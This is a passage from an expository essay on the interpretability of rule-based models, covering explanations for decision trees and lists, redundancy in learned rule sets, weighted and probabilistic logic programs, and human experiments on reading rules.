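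The argument works for any order of the boxes, so even the smallest correct tree has such a path. Methods that search for optimal trees penalise errors and leaves, but neither penalty removes the path. Written as a rule set, the same policy has m single-condition rules ("if box 7 is ticked, deny"), and each rule is already an abductive explanation.

Real trees have the same problem to varying degrees. Izza and colleagues examined published examples of optimal sparse trees, the kind that Rudin's group recommends, and found needless conditions on 55% to 75% of their paths. In one tree for tic-tac-toe positions, a path tests five features when two of them are enough to determine the answer. They also examined trees from Interpretable AI, a tool built for learning readable trees. In those trees, which were at most six levels deep, the share of paths with needless conditions was 86% on a dataset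 of car evaluations, 33% on census incomes and zero on handwritten digits.

*No silver bullet* gives the example of a published decision tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease. One of the tree's longest paths has 19 tests, at least 10 of which are unnecessary. A doctor who reads that path as the reason for a diagnosis has to consider at least 10 findings that made no difference.

For trees, a computer can remove this padding quickly. Every path that ends in a different answer conflicts with the input on at least one feature, and an explanation has to keep at least one such feature for each of these paths. In the two-test tree, the only path to 0 is x1 = 0, x2 = 0. The input x1 = 0, x2 = 1 conflicts with it only at x2, so the explanation must keep x2. Izza and colleagues' program drops features one at a time, as long as those left still conflict with every path to a different answer.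 Its running time grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree times the number of features, and was negligible in their experiments.

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means having succinct explanations. This seems too strong for most purposes. A tree's path is always a sufficient reason, and a person working out the answer by hand has to go through the tests on that path anyway. Quoting only the rule that applied in a decision list is worse than quoting a tree's path, because the short reason can be false.

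### Why explaining a list is hard

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021) proved in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* that no method comparable to tree pruning exists for decision lists unless P = NP. One of their constructions shows why. It starts from the satisfiability problem (SAT), which is to decide whether any combination of values meets all of a set of requirements such as "a guarantor or two years of credit history". SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for solving every case would prove that P = NP.

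Loan requirements can be written as a rule set that approves by default and has one rule per requirement, denying anyone who breaks it, such as "no guarantor and under two years of history, deny". Some possible applicant gets a loan exactly when the requirements are jointly satisfiable. If nobody could get a loan, the abductive explanation for denying an applicant who breaks a requirement is the empty set, because no feature makes a difference. If somebody could, the explanation must contain at least one feature. A fast method for finding explanations would therefore solve SAT quickly.

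Since every rule in this construction denies, the order of the rules doesn't matter, so the argument also covers rule sets. A tree avoids the difficulty because it lists its outcomes explicitly, and a reader only has to look for a leaf marked "approve" to find out whether it ever approves anyone. Logic programs can express any decision list, so they are at least as hard to explain in the worst case.

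A rejected customer may care more about what would have to change to reverse the decision. For a decision tree, a computer can list every minimal set of changes in polynomial time, because each path that ends in a different answer gives at most one. *No silver bullet* proves that for a decision list, it is NP-complete even to decide whether any change would reverse the answer.

### When a rule is its own explanation

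With some rule sets, a reader can quote the rule that applied as a correct explanation. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives two conditions that are together sufficient for this.

The first requirement is that the rule set has no *negative overlap*, meaning that no possible input satisfies two rules with different conclusions. Satisfying a rule's conditions is then sufficient to get that rule's answer. Rudin's example of hundreds of rules for denying loans meets this requirement because all the rules have the same conclusion.

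The second is that no rule contains a redundant condition. Siala and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A condition is *locally redundant* if the rest of its own rule implies it. For example, "income above 20,000" is locally redundant in a rule that also requires an income above 50,000. A condition is *globally redundant* if other rules already cover every case that it excludes. Suppose the bank in the four-rule version of the loan policy stopped accepting guarantors. One ground for denial would become "income below 20,000". The condition "income of at least 20,000" in the debt rule would be globally redundant, because the bank would already deny everyone with a lower income.

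If a set passes both tests, the conditions of any rule that applies are an abductive explanation, and a reader can copy them down without further thought. (The result doesn't help with the default answer, which has no conditions to copy.)

The hardness result still applies. Checking two rules for overlap is usually easy, since they can't overlap if one requires a value that the other forbids. Checking a rule for global redundancy means comparing it with all the others at once, which can be as hard as SAT, but a computer needs to do this only once, before anyone reads the rules, instead of once for every prediction. The computer can also delete the redundant conditions it finds, although different orders of deletion may leave different rule sets.

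### Conflicts and redundancy in learned models

Siala and colleagues tested whether existing tools produce rule sets of this kind, mostly on datasets from the public UCI repository. They learned rules with the data-mining toolkit Orange and with Boomer, which builds an ensemble of rules and adds up their scores. They also trained decision trees with scikit-learn, which grows trees greedily, and with Interpretable AI, which looks for optimal ones.

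For each model they used a SAT solver to search for overlaps and redundant conditions, with a limit of one hour. Across all the tools, 57 of 736 models ran out of time. These are the results for classification models that finished:

| Learner | Models | Average rules or paths | Pairs with different conclusions that overlap | Models with globally redundant conditions | Average share of such conditions in those models |
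|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 115 | 175 | 50% | 13 | under 1% |
| Boomer | 164 | 97 | 99% | 20 | under 1% |
| scikit-learn trees | 175 | 35 | 0% | 175 | 33% |
| Interpretable AI trees | 177 | 17 | 0% | 135 | 10% |

A set of 175 rules split evenly between two answers has about 7,700 pairs of rules that give different answers. If half of those pairs overlap, there are more than 3,800 in which either rule could fail to decide a case that satisfies it. A reader of an Orange rule set therefore can't assume that a rule decides any given case that satisfies it without knowing how Orange breaks ties.

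The 99% figure for Boomer is less alarming than it looks. Siala and colleagues capped Boomer at 100 rules, and its models averaged 49 distinct outputs because each rule contributes a numerical score. Two rules that support the same answer with different scores therefore count as a conflict. Boomer's rules are also meant to overlap, since it achieves its accuracy by combining many weak rules. The figure does confirm that no single rule explains a Boomer prediction.

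Both overlap figures also include inputs that may never occur. The checks excluded contradictions, such as a length that is both 17 and above 30, but they used no facts about the world, such as that a child can't hold a mortgage. Some of the overlaps in Orange's rule sets probably involve only impossible cases. Siala and colleagues' method can use such facts if somebody writes them down.

The rules overlap partly because they are short. Orange's rules averaged a little over two conditions and Boomer's slightly under two. Two rules are certain never to apply to the same case only if they contain contradictory conditions on some feature, and short rules often have no feature in common. "If debt is above 10,000, deny" and "if the applicant has a guarantor, approve" are both easy to read, but they conflict for every applicant who has a guarantor and debt above 10,000. Shortening a rule therefore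 tends to make it less reliable as an explanation.

Trees have the opposite problem. Their paths never overlap, because every input follows exactly one, but each path must include the result of every test above it. In the two-test tree, the needless condition, x1 = 0, also keeps the second path separate from the first. All 175 scikit-learn classification trees that finished had globally redundant conditions, which made up a third of their conditions on average. The trees from Interpretable AI were smaller and had a much lower share of redundant conditions.

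Local redundancy was less common in classification trees, at 7% of conditions in the affected scikit-learn trees and 3% in those from Interpretable AI. It occurs when a path tests the same quantity twice, for example first for an income above 20,000 and later for one above 50,000. In trees that predict a number, local redundancy reached 18% of conditions with scikit-learn and 15% with Interpretable AI, while global redundancy almost disappeared. A condition can be globally redundant only if another path gives exactly the same prediction, which is rare when nearly every leaf predicts a different number.

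### What a solver can do

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so none of the hardness results show that typical models are hard to explain. Modern SAT solvers quickly solve many large practical problems.

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested this on decision lists. They trained CN2 on five splits of each of 72 datasets, which gave 360 lists with between 6 and 2,055 rules. Their program translates a list into a logical formula and uses a SAT solver to search for an input that keeps certain values but gets a different answer. For the approved loan applicant, the program might keep the income and the guarantor and let everything else vary. The solver would find an applicant with three missed payments, so missed payments must stay in the explanation. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the kept values are sufficient.

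The largest formulas had almost four million clauses, but the program still found every abductive explanation for every row of all 360 datasets, on a laptop and within a limit of 30 minutes per list. Explaining one prediction of a list with 2,000 rules is therefore not a serious computational problem in practice. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva left out sparse learners such as CORELS because the lists these learners produced were too short to be interesting. This supports Rudin's preference for such models, since a person can explain a three-rule list without a solver.

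But when a solver computes the explanation, the reader relies on a tool, much as they would with a neural network. They can check only some of its answers. If the answer is that some values are insufficient, the solver can produce a counterexample for the reader to run through the list. To check an answer that the values are sufficient, the reader would have to rule out every possible counterexample, which is the hard problem they wanted to avoid, so they have to trust the solver or another program that checks it.

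The explanations can also be long. Their average length ranged from one feature on some datasets to 15.8 on others. Even when no value can be removed, a set of 16 has more than twice the seven or so items that Rudin thinks people can handle at once.

### Comparing classes of models

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposes measuring the interpretability of a kind of model by how much computation it takes to find explanations. Under its definition, one class of models is more interpretable than another for a given question if answering that question falls in a strictly lower complexity class. The paper compares decision trees (and a slightly more general kind of diagram) with single artificial neurons and multilayer neural networks, all with yes-or-no inputs.

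| Question | Decision tree | Single neuron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse the answer? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Are these values sufficient for the answer? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Which sufficient set has the fewest features? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some values are fixed, how many inputs get the answer 1? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

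Problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ can be hard even for a program with a perfect SAT solver. The class #P covers counting problems, and this kind of counting also makes exact inference in probabilistic logic programs computationally demanding.

Trees do better than multilayer networks on all four questions, as most people would expect. The comparison with a single neuron is less clear. To find the smallest reason for a neuron's answer, one ranks the features by how strongly their values push towards the answer, then adds them in that order until the remaining features can't reverse it. Features in a tree can't be ranked this way. Dropping unneeded features one at a time gives a set that can't be reduced further, but finding the set with the fewest features may require searching an enormous number of combinations.

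Barceló and colleagues did not study rule lists, but results for lists can be added to the table. Finding the smallest change that reverses a list's answer is at least as hard as deciding whether any change does, which is NP-complete. Checking whether a set of values is sufficient has no polynomial-time method unless P = NP. Although a decision list looks much more like a tree than a neural network, these two questions are therefore hard for it in the worst case, as they are for the network.

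In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) confirm that decision lists and rule sets are harder to explain than trees, and ask whether the problem gets easier when some quantity is small. Limiting the number of features that may change helps less than one might hope. With 100 yes-or-no features, trying every change of exactly three features takes 161,700 runs of the model, but trying every change of exactly five takes about 75 million. They prove that the problem is W[2]-hard for rule sets and lists, which makes it unlikely that any method avoids this kind of growth altogether.

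The ranking of models also depends on whether the question concerns one input or all of them. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) considers the smallest set of features that settles the answer for every input. For decision trees, finding this set takes polynomial time, although finding the smallest reason for a single answer is NP-complete. A feature belongs to the global set if changing it alone can ever change an answer, so each feature can be tested separately. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) shows that several kinds of explanation stay tractable for an ensemble of a few trees, but not for an ensemble of a few linear models.

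These worst-case classes are a poor guide to how long a computation takes on an actual model. Decision lists and neural networks can share a class and still differ greatly in practice. A solver handled decision lists with 2,000 rules on a laptop, but Marques-Silva names scaling to complex models as the best-known limitation of formal explanation.

Barceló and colleagues also state that their measure isn't a claim about people. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports an experiment in which people worked out the outputs of decision trees more accurately than those of logistic regression, which amounts to a single neuron. The complexity results, however, rank neither model above the other.

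## Weights and probabilities attached to rules

Many learned rule models add up weighted rules, much as logistic regression adds up weighted inputs. Weights and probabilities are a natural way to resolve conflicts between rules and to represent rules that are only sometimes right. But they make it harder to predict the model's conclusion from a single rule. Someone who reads "if a claim has this sign, it is fraudulent" knows what the model will conclude about any claim with that sign. If the rule adds "with probability 0.1", the conclusion also depends on the rest of the program.

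### What a probability on a rule means

ProbLog uses the *distribution semantics*, which Taisuke Sato introduced in 1995 and which gave the 0.99 for the applicant with two solvent guarantors. Each of the four ordinary programs in that calculation is a possible world. If each uncertain fact has its own probability p, and L is the set of those that are true in a world, then

P(L) = (product of p over the facts in L) × (product of 1 − p over the other facts).

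The probability of a query is the sum of P(L) over all worlds L in which the program proves it. *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* (2010) describes this as the chance that a randomly sampled program can prove the query.

*Explanations as Programs in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (Vidal, 2022) gives a small example. Ann and Bob are each stressed with probability 0.8, and Bob influences Carl with probability 0.3. People smoke if they are stressed or if a smoker influences them. The three uncertain facts can each be true or false, which gives eight possible worlds. Carl smokes in the two where Bob is stressed and influences him. Those worlds have probabilities 0.192 (Ann is stressed too) and 0.048 (she isn't), so Carl smokes with probability 0.24.

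The number on a rule is easy to interpret by itself, but its effect on an answer depends on at least three other things.

How much a rule raises a probability depends on the other rules. Suppose an insurer's program has ten rules of the form `0.1::fraud(X) :- sign_1(X)`, one per warning sign, and a claim shows all ten signs. The program fails to prove fraud only if all ten rules fail, which has probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so the probability of fraud is about 0.65. With nine rules it would be about 0.61. The tenth rule would add 0.10 if it were the only rule, but here it adds only 0.039 because it makes a difference only when the other nine fail.

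This also affects what a reader can conclude from a learned probability. If two signs always occur together and 19% of the claims that show them are fraudulent, probabilities of 0.1 and 0.1 on the two rules fit the data as well as 0.19 and 0, or 0.05 and 0.147. A reader who sees 0.19 on one rule and 0 on the other might conclude that only one of the signs matters, which the data do not show.

**Shared facts.** Suppose an applicant has two guarantors who work at the same factory:

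```
0.5::factory_open.  0.5::willing(ben).  0.5::willing(cara).
backed :- factory_open, willing(ben).
backed :- factory_open, willing(cara).
```

Each proof has probability 0.25, but the two are not independent, because both fail if the factory closes. The applicant is backed in three of the eight equally likely worlds, so the correct probability is 0.375. Treating the proofs as independent would give 1 − 0.75², or 0.4375. The shared fact is easy to see here, but in a larger program it could be several clauses below the two rules a reader is comparing.

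The effect of a rule's probability depends on the size of the domain. Under a rule that a person catches an infection from each infected contact with probability 0.01, someone with 10 infected contacts has a 0.10 probability of catching it, and someone with 500 has a 0.99 probability. An auditor who saw the 0.01 and dismissed the rule as negligible would be badly wrong about a nurse in a large hospital.

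Such programs are therefore only partly decomposable. A reader can understand 0.01 as the risk from one contact and check it against medical data. But they can't tell from the number how much the rule contributes to an answer, or even whether it matters more than a rule with probability 0.9.

### Why exact inference is hard

A program with n uncertain facts has 2^n worlds, so listing them becomes impractical at a few dozen facts. Inference can still be easy when the proofs share no uncertain facts. The contact rule with 500 contacts has 2^500 worlds, but each contact provides a separate proof, so the probability of the conclusion is 1 − 0.99^500, which a pocket calculator can compute.

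Overlapping proofs make the exact probability of a query hard to compute. A standard example, used in *DNF Sampling for ProbLog Inference* (2010), is a network whose links each exist with some probability, and the query is whether a path connects two points. Different paths reuse the same links. One way to get the exact answer from a list of paths is to add their probabilities, subtract the probability that both paths in each pair exist, add back the probability for each triple, and so on. For 20 paths, this sum has more than a million terms. *Infinite probability computation by cyclic explanation graphs* (2013) notes that the number of proofs is also exponential in general.

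Practical systems compress the problem by collecting the proofs into a Boolean formula, and they can factor out parts that many proofs share. This often works well, but a person can't easily check the result by hand.

A system can also stop early and report bounds on a query's probability, as *Lazy Explanation-Based Approximation for Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2015) describes. Any set of proofs of the query gives a lower bound, since there may be more proofs, and any set of explanations for its negation gives an upper bound. Reporting both is an honest way to present a partial calculation, because the gap between them is the probability not yet accounted for.

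### Markov logic

In ProbLog, the number on a rule is at least the probability of something. This is not true in *Markov logic*, which Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos introduced in 2006. A Markov logic network is a list of logical formulas, called soft constraints, each with a weight. A world can violate a soft constraint, but each violation makes the world less likely. The probability of a world A is

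P(A) = exp(w₁n₁(A) + w₂n₂(A) + …) / Z,

where nᵢ(A) is the number of ways of filling in the variables that satisfy formula i in A, and Z is the sum of the same expression over all possible worlds, so that the probabilities add up to 1. PoE-World combines its weighted programs in a similar way.

*Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic networks* (Koponen, 2025) describes, as an example, a network in which "friends either both smoke or both don't" has weight 2 and "smokers get cancer" has weight 3. The weight of 3 means that if two worlds differ only in that one more person satisfies the formula in the first, the first is e³, or about 20, times as likely as the second. It doesn't give the share of smokers who get cancer. To turn the weight into a probability for a particular person, a reader needs the other formulas, their weights and the number of people.

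Changing the number of people can distort the probabilities a weighted formula produces. Suppose the only formula is "if a contact has flu, the patient has flu", with weight w, and nobody knows who has flu. Every contact satisfies the formula if the patient has flu, but only healthy contacts satisfy it if the patient is healthy. Each contact therefore multiplies the odds that the patient is ill by 2e^w / (1 + e^w), which is greater than 1 for any positive weight.

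| Number of contacts | Chance of flu, weight 0.1 | Chance of flu, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 59% |
| 10 | 62% | 98% |
| 100 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The choice of weight matters a great deal with ten contacts but hardly at all with 500, when the patient is almost certain to have flu even though there is no evidence that any contact is ill. If a second formula, "the patient does not have flu", is added, the problem still returns as the number of contacts grows, because this formula counts once while the contact formula counts once per contact.

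The ProbLog rule's answer also rose with the number of contacts, but it should have, because each additional contact was known to be infected. In the Markov logic network, the answer rises because of how the model counts.

*Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks and relational logistic regression* (2021) credits David Poole and colleagues with showing in 2014 that, for a small class of formulas, the model's conclusions become independent of the learned weights as the domain grows. Koponen describes such weights as losing their meaning on sufficiently large domains. This matters because people often train on a small domain and apply the result to a larger one. According to *Domain Aware Markov Logic Networks* (Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2018), most weight-learning methods ignore domain size, which often leads to extreme probabilities on domains of other sizes.

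Their remedy is to scale the weights down as the domain grows, which made predictions significantly more accurate on a standard friends-and-smokers benchmark. Dividing the weight by the number of contacts would also help in the flu example, because the weight would still affect the probability. For any large number of contacts, a weight of 1 would give about 62% and a weight of 0.1 about 51%.

But scaling the weights doesn't work in general. Tousinejad and Koponen (2026), in *Random coloured digraphs defined by a Markov logic network*, studied networks with just one property, P(x), and one relation, R(x,y). They proved that dividing the weights by the domain size makes the probability of every first-order sentence approach 0 or 1 as the domain grows, and that the weights then don't affect the limit.

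Tousinejad and Koponen's results for unscaled weights are even more awkward for a reader. As the domain grows, the probabilities of all sentences may approach 0 or 1, they may settle at values in between, or the probability of some sentence may never settle. The same formulas can produce all three behaviours with weights that differ by an arbitrarily small amount, which nobody could notice by reading the network. They do give an efficient algorithm for working out which behaviour a network of this kind will have.

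A large weight doesn't guarantee that a rule will hold. Koponen considers a soft constraint that, in its simplest form, nobody is linked to more than one other person. Raising the weight makes a violation ever less likely if the number of people is fixed, but adding people makes one ever more likely at any fixed weight, however high. A safety reviewer who saw "never do X" with a weight of 50 would therefore need to know how many opportunities for X there will be.

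Domain size is less of a problem for models whose dependencies all run in one direction, including many probabilistic logic programs. Koponen cites fairly general results that their probabilities settle as the domain grows. This is a weak guarantee, though, because a probability can change greatly before it settles. The probability from the contact rule climbs from 0.10 to 0.99 before settling at 1.

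Markov logic has the advantage that it can describe influences that run both ways, which the directed models that Koponen compares it with cannot. For example, one Markov logic formula can capture that my having flu makes it more likely that you have it, and vice versa. However, Koponen reports that no known algorithm computes the probability of an arbitrary sentence in time polynomial in the sizes of the domain, the network and the sentence.

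### Learned clauses and boosted rules

People rarely write these numbers by hand. *Structure learners* find both the clauses and their probabilities. SLIPCOVER, by Elena Bellodi and Fabrizio Riguzzi, searches for promising individual clauses, then adds them to a program one at a time and keeps those that make the training data more likely.

LIFTCOVER, by Arnaud Nguembang Fadja and Riguzzi, restricts the form of the program to make learning faster. Every clause must conclude the same target predicate, and nothing in its conditions may be uncertain. The probability of a query is then

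1 − (1 − p₁)^m₁ × (1 − p₂)^m₂ × …,

where pᵢ is the probability of clause i and mᵢ is the number of ways its conditions hold for the case at hand. The fraud and contact rules both have this form.

This restriction helps readers as well as computers, because it rules out hidden shared facts and lets a person check any answer with a calculator. But because of the exponents, the clause with the highest probability may not be the most important. A clause with probability 0.01 that applies in 500 ways contributes more than a clause with probability 0.9 that applies once. LIFTCOVER also drops clauses whose probability is below a user-set threshold, and a threshold of 0.02 would delete the contact rule. The number of clauses is also a poor guide to complexity, since one clause can stand for 500 separate uncertain events.

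In *boosted* rule sets such as SLIPPER's, the weights are harder to interpret because each rule corrects the ones before it, and its weight measures what it adds at that point in the sequence. SLIPPER sets the weight to roughly half the logarithm of the ratio between the total importance of the cases the rule gets right and that of the cases it gets wrong. Suppose a rule is right about 90 cases and wrong about 10. If SLIPPER learns it first, when all cases count equally, its weight is ½ ln 9, or about 1.1. If earlier rules have already failed on those 10 cases, so that each now counts nine times as much as any of the other 90, its weight is zero. A person can still add up the weights by hand in SLIPPER's sets of seven to nine rules, but not in Boomer's sets of around a hundred.

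### Where the decision is made

Weights can determine so much of a model's output that the rules are no longer a useful description of the model. In *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025) report an example from a comparison of their own method with the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL). RRL is a neural network whose units each compute an "and" or an "or" of simple conditions. Its final linear layer gives every unit a weight for each class, adds up the weights of the active units and picks the class with the highest total.

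A Neural Logic Network uses similar units but has no linear layer. Any active rule is a reason to predict its class. During training, the weights inside a rule are fractions, which Perreault and colleagues consider hard to read together. For example, a concept with weights of 0.80 for "ball", −0.65 for "green" and 0.15 for "heavy" is probably a ball, probably not green and possibly heavy. After training, their program rounds each of these weights to −1, 0 or 1, which could turn this concept into "a ball that is not green".

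These are averages over five training runs. The F1 score, out of 100, balances false alarms against missed cases.

| Dataset | Neural Logic Network: rules | Conditions per rule | F1 | RRL: rules | Conditions per rule | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 8.0 | 3.0 | 100 | 313.6 | 2.0 | 100 |
| Chess endgame | 9.2 | 5.6 | 99.3 | 461.8 | 1.6 | 99.5 |
| Monk's second problem | 18.6 | 5.7 | 79.2 | 101.0 | 2.1 | 95.3 |
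| Kidney disease | 6.8 | 2.5 | 98.1 | 35.0 | 1.1 | 98.9 |
| Census income | 69.2 | 22.5 | 65.4 | 2,855.2 | 4.0 | 80.3 |

The tic-tac-toe task is to determine whether × has won, and the Neural Logic Network learned exactly the eight winning lines. RRL also made no mistakes, but it used more than 300 rules with about two conditions each. A rule with two conditions cannot describe three crosses in a row, so the weights must be combining partial rules to get the right answer. Perreault and colleagues conclude that RRL's real decision rules are probably in the linear layer.

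The results on Monk's second problem, an artificial puzzle with 15 known rules, support this. RRL recovered none of the 15 but still predicted much better than the Neural Logic Network, which recovered about half. Someone who read all of RRL's rules without their weights would learn little about why it predicted so well.

Perreault and colleagues developed the competing method, so their comparison may not show RRL at its most readable. Their method produced shorter rule sets but scored 15 F1 points lower on the census data, where it still needed roughly 1,500 conditions in total. During training, it also treats concepts in the same layer as independent even when they are built from the same parts, which is the mistake that gave 0.4375 for the two guarantors. Perreault and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is usually false, but say that avoiding it would make the computation intractable.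 Rounding the weights removes the problem completely only when all the inputs are yes-or-no and no probabilities remain attached to the rules.

The kidney data show the difference on a smaller scale. For each method, the researchers merged the models from the five runs and looked for a small model that classified all 400 patients correctly. The Neural Logic Network model has four rules, one of which is "if the patient has diabetes, the patient has chronic kidney disease". The RRL model has 13 rules. In it, diabetes adds 0.31 to the score for kidney disease and subtracts 0.30 from the score against it, while a serum creatinine level of at most 1.27 counts for about 1.00 in the other direction. A reader has to add up the weights to find out whether diabetes changes the classification of a particular patient.

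The diabetes rule is much easier to read, and it happened to hold for these 400 patients, but it is false in general because many people with diabetes have healthy kidneys. In RRL's version, diabetes is one risk factor among several, which is closer to what a doctor would say.

### Explaining an answer by its most probable proof

The best argument for attaching probabilities to rules is that much of what people want to predict is uncertain, and a rule without a number can hide that. If the uncertainty is real, removing the probabilities makes the model simpler but wrong. For example, the rule "Drugs associated with tachycardia are also associated with hypotension" would mislead a pharmacologist who didn't know that it held in only 63% of cases.

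A reader can see why a program gave an answer by looking at the proofs, starting with the most probable, without following the whole calculation. The probability of a proof is the product of the probabilities of the facts it uses, with each fact counted once.

Vidal's tool xgen turns each proof into a small program containing only the clauses and facts that the proof needs, and users can hide predicates they don't care about. In an extended version of the smoking example, Ann influences Bob with probability 0.1. The first explanation of why Carl smokes, with probability 0.24, is that Bob influences him (0.3) and Bob smokes because he is stressed (0.8). The second, with probability 0.024, is that Ann smokes because she is stressed and influences Bob, who influences Carl. The combined probability is 0.2448, so a reader who sees only the first explanation has seen the one that accounts for nearly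 all of it.

Vidal argues that this is better than showing the most probable world, another traditional kind of explanation. A world lists the truth value of every uncertain fact, relevant or not, so the reader has to find the reasoning. The most probable world can also point to a different cause than the most probable proof does. In one of Vidal's examples, a player wins if red and green are both true (with probabilities 0.4 and 0.9) or if blue and yellow are (0.5 and 0.6). The most probable proof uses red and green, but in the most probable world where the player wins, red is false and the player wins through blue and yellow.

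Rules with "not" make explanations longer, because a condition can fail in many ways. *Explaining Explanations in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (Vidal, 2024) uses a program in which people catch covid from infected contacts unless they are protected by a mask or vaccination. With an earlier method, the statement that one person is unprotected leads to 12 nearly identical branches, and the same statement about two people leads to 144. Vidal replaces them with a single proof and a compact logical expression. The program can then print a justification in plain English: the first person has covid because they had contact with a second person who tested positive, and either wore no protective mask and were not vaccinated, or wore no such mask and are vulnerable and not young.

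The main thing such an explanation omits is the other proofs. It works well for Carl because one proof accounts for most of the probability. For the fraudulent claim with ten signs, the best proof has a probability of 0.10, while the answer has a probability of 0.65. For the person with 500 infected contacts, the best proof names one contact and has a probability of 0.01, and a reader would need 69 proofs to reach a combined probability of one half. "This person has 500 infected contacts, and each carries a 1% risk" is a much better explanation, but it summarises the proofs instead of choosing among them.

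A reader can't add up the probabilities of the proofs they are shown, either. In a simpler version of the covid program, the two proofs that a person is infected have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.36, which sum to more than 1, while the correct probability of infection is 0.936. The reader also can't tell from a proof whether its probabilities were estimated well, or what the same rules would predict in a larger population.

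Vidal's two papers show that the explanations are logically correct, but they don't test whether people understand them. The 2022 paper leaves a study of how useful the explanations are to future work, and the 2024 paper describes a prototype. *Understanding ProbLog as Probabilistic Argumentation* (2023), which recasts ProbLog's reasoning as arguments for and against a conclusion, also leaves open whether its explanations would increase users' trust.

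Trust would be a poor measure, since a clear but incomplete explanation might increase it without good reason. It would be better to ask readers how the answer would change if the fact in the explanation were false. For Carl, they would be right to expect a large drop, because without Bob's stress the probability falls from 0.24 to 0.024. They would be wrong to expect one for the person with 500 contacts, because removing the contact named in the best proof leaves the probability at 0.993.

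## Experiments with people reading rule sets

Researchers who describe a rule set as readable have usually judged it only by reading it themselves. A few have tested readability by giving rules to other people, asking questions about them and timing the answers. Most of these tests used rule sets about as long as the five-rule loan list, so their results are much more informative about small models than about large ones.

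### What slows readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, asked people to use rules about the tastes of imaginary aliens. Each rule linked a setting, such as a weekend, to kinds of food the alien would like. In a parallel version, the rules linked symptoms to kinds of medicine. Because the aliens were invented, readers couldn't rely on what they knew about food or medicine.

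People did three tasks. In *simulation*, they read a description of an alien and picked a recommendation that followed the rules. In *verification*, they checked whether a given recommendation followed the rules. In the *what-if* task, they worked out whether a recommendation would become right or wrong if one fact about the alien changed, for example if it were anxious instead of hoarse.

Lage and colleagues ran six experiments and recruited 150 people for each through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk. They kept only those who answered all three practice questions correctly, either in the first set or in a second set given to anyone who made a mistake. They also excluded six people who spent more than five minutes on a single question. This left between 52 and 70 people per experiment, for a total of 367 of the original 900.

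Two experiments, one on food and one on medicine, varied the size of the rule set: 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each line's conclusion. Two more varied the number of intermediate concepts from 1 to 5. An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that the rules can use repeatedly, like `backed` in the loan program. The last two varied how often the conditions that described the alien appeared in the rules. These are the estimated effects on response time, among readers who answered correctly:

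| Change to the rules | Extra seconds, medicine | Extra seconds, food | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 | medicine only |
| One more term in each conclusion | 2.4 | 1.6 | medicine only |
| One more intermediate concept | 6.0 | 5.9 | both |
| Defining the concepts by name on separate lines | 13.0 | 7.9 | both |
| One more appearance of the relevant conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 | neither |

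The last column follows the p-values that Lage and colleagues report, which contradict their own summary. They write that the two size effects were significant only for food. But they corrected for the number of tests, and with the 66 tests in their table, a p-value has to be below about 0.0008 to be significant. Their technical report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), gives p-values for lines of 0.00001 in the medicine version and 0.003 in the food version, so only the medicine result passes. Three other sentences in the paper swap the two versions in the same way, so someone probably mixed up the labels. The mix-up hardly affects the estimated effect, which is about one second per line in both versions, but the evidence for a size effect is clearly stronger in one than in the other.

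The type of question mattered more than the length of the rule set. Going from 2 lines to 10 added eight or nine seconds to response times, while what-if questions in the same experiments took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions. Readers were significantly less accurate on what-if questions in five of the six experiments, even though a guess had a 50% chance of being right. Asking whether a raise could make a loan applicant lose approval is a what-if question, and the experiments suggest that people find such questions hard even when the rules fit on one screen.

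None of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy, but this doesn't show that people read ten lines as reliably as two. Lage and colleagues told readers to put accuracy ahead of speed, so most of the difficulty probably showed up as extra time. They also removed the people who were most likely to make mistakes.

Readers were faster when a rule spelled out a combination of conditions in full than when it used a name defined elsewhere. This surprised Lage and colleagues, who had expected definitions to help. Part of the difference may arise because each definition adds a line. At about one second per line, however, that would explain only around three seconds for a set with three concepts. The rest may come from readers having to move between the definition and the rule.

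The design also gave names little chance to be useful. According to the technical report, readers had to work through every concept to reach the answer, and each name appeared only twice. A name that replaces the same five conditions in forty rules might save a lot of reading. (In some experiments with logic programs, recognisable names for intermediate predicates did speed readers up.)

Repeating conditions barely slowed readers down. Lage and colleagues therefore suggest that designers who work to reduce overlap between rules might do better to limit length and new concepts. This seems right for reading speed, but avoiding negative overlap is still worthwhile because it lets a person quote a rule as a sufficient reason for its answer.

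### Comparing tables, trees, lists and sets

Other experiments held the task fixed and changed the form of the model. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) tested decision tables, binary trees, ordinary if-then rules, and oblique rules, which compare a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold. People were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with tables than with the other forms, and afterwards they voted tables the easiest to use.

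*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) reviews the experiment by Huysmans and colleagues and reports that larger models also led to slower, less accurate and less confident answers, though the pattern was weaker in some parts of the study. Huysmans and colleagues suggested that models become impractical beyond some level of complexity.

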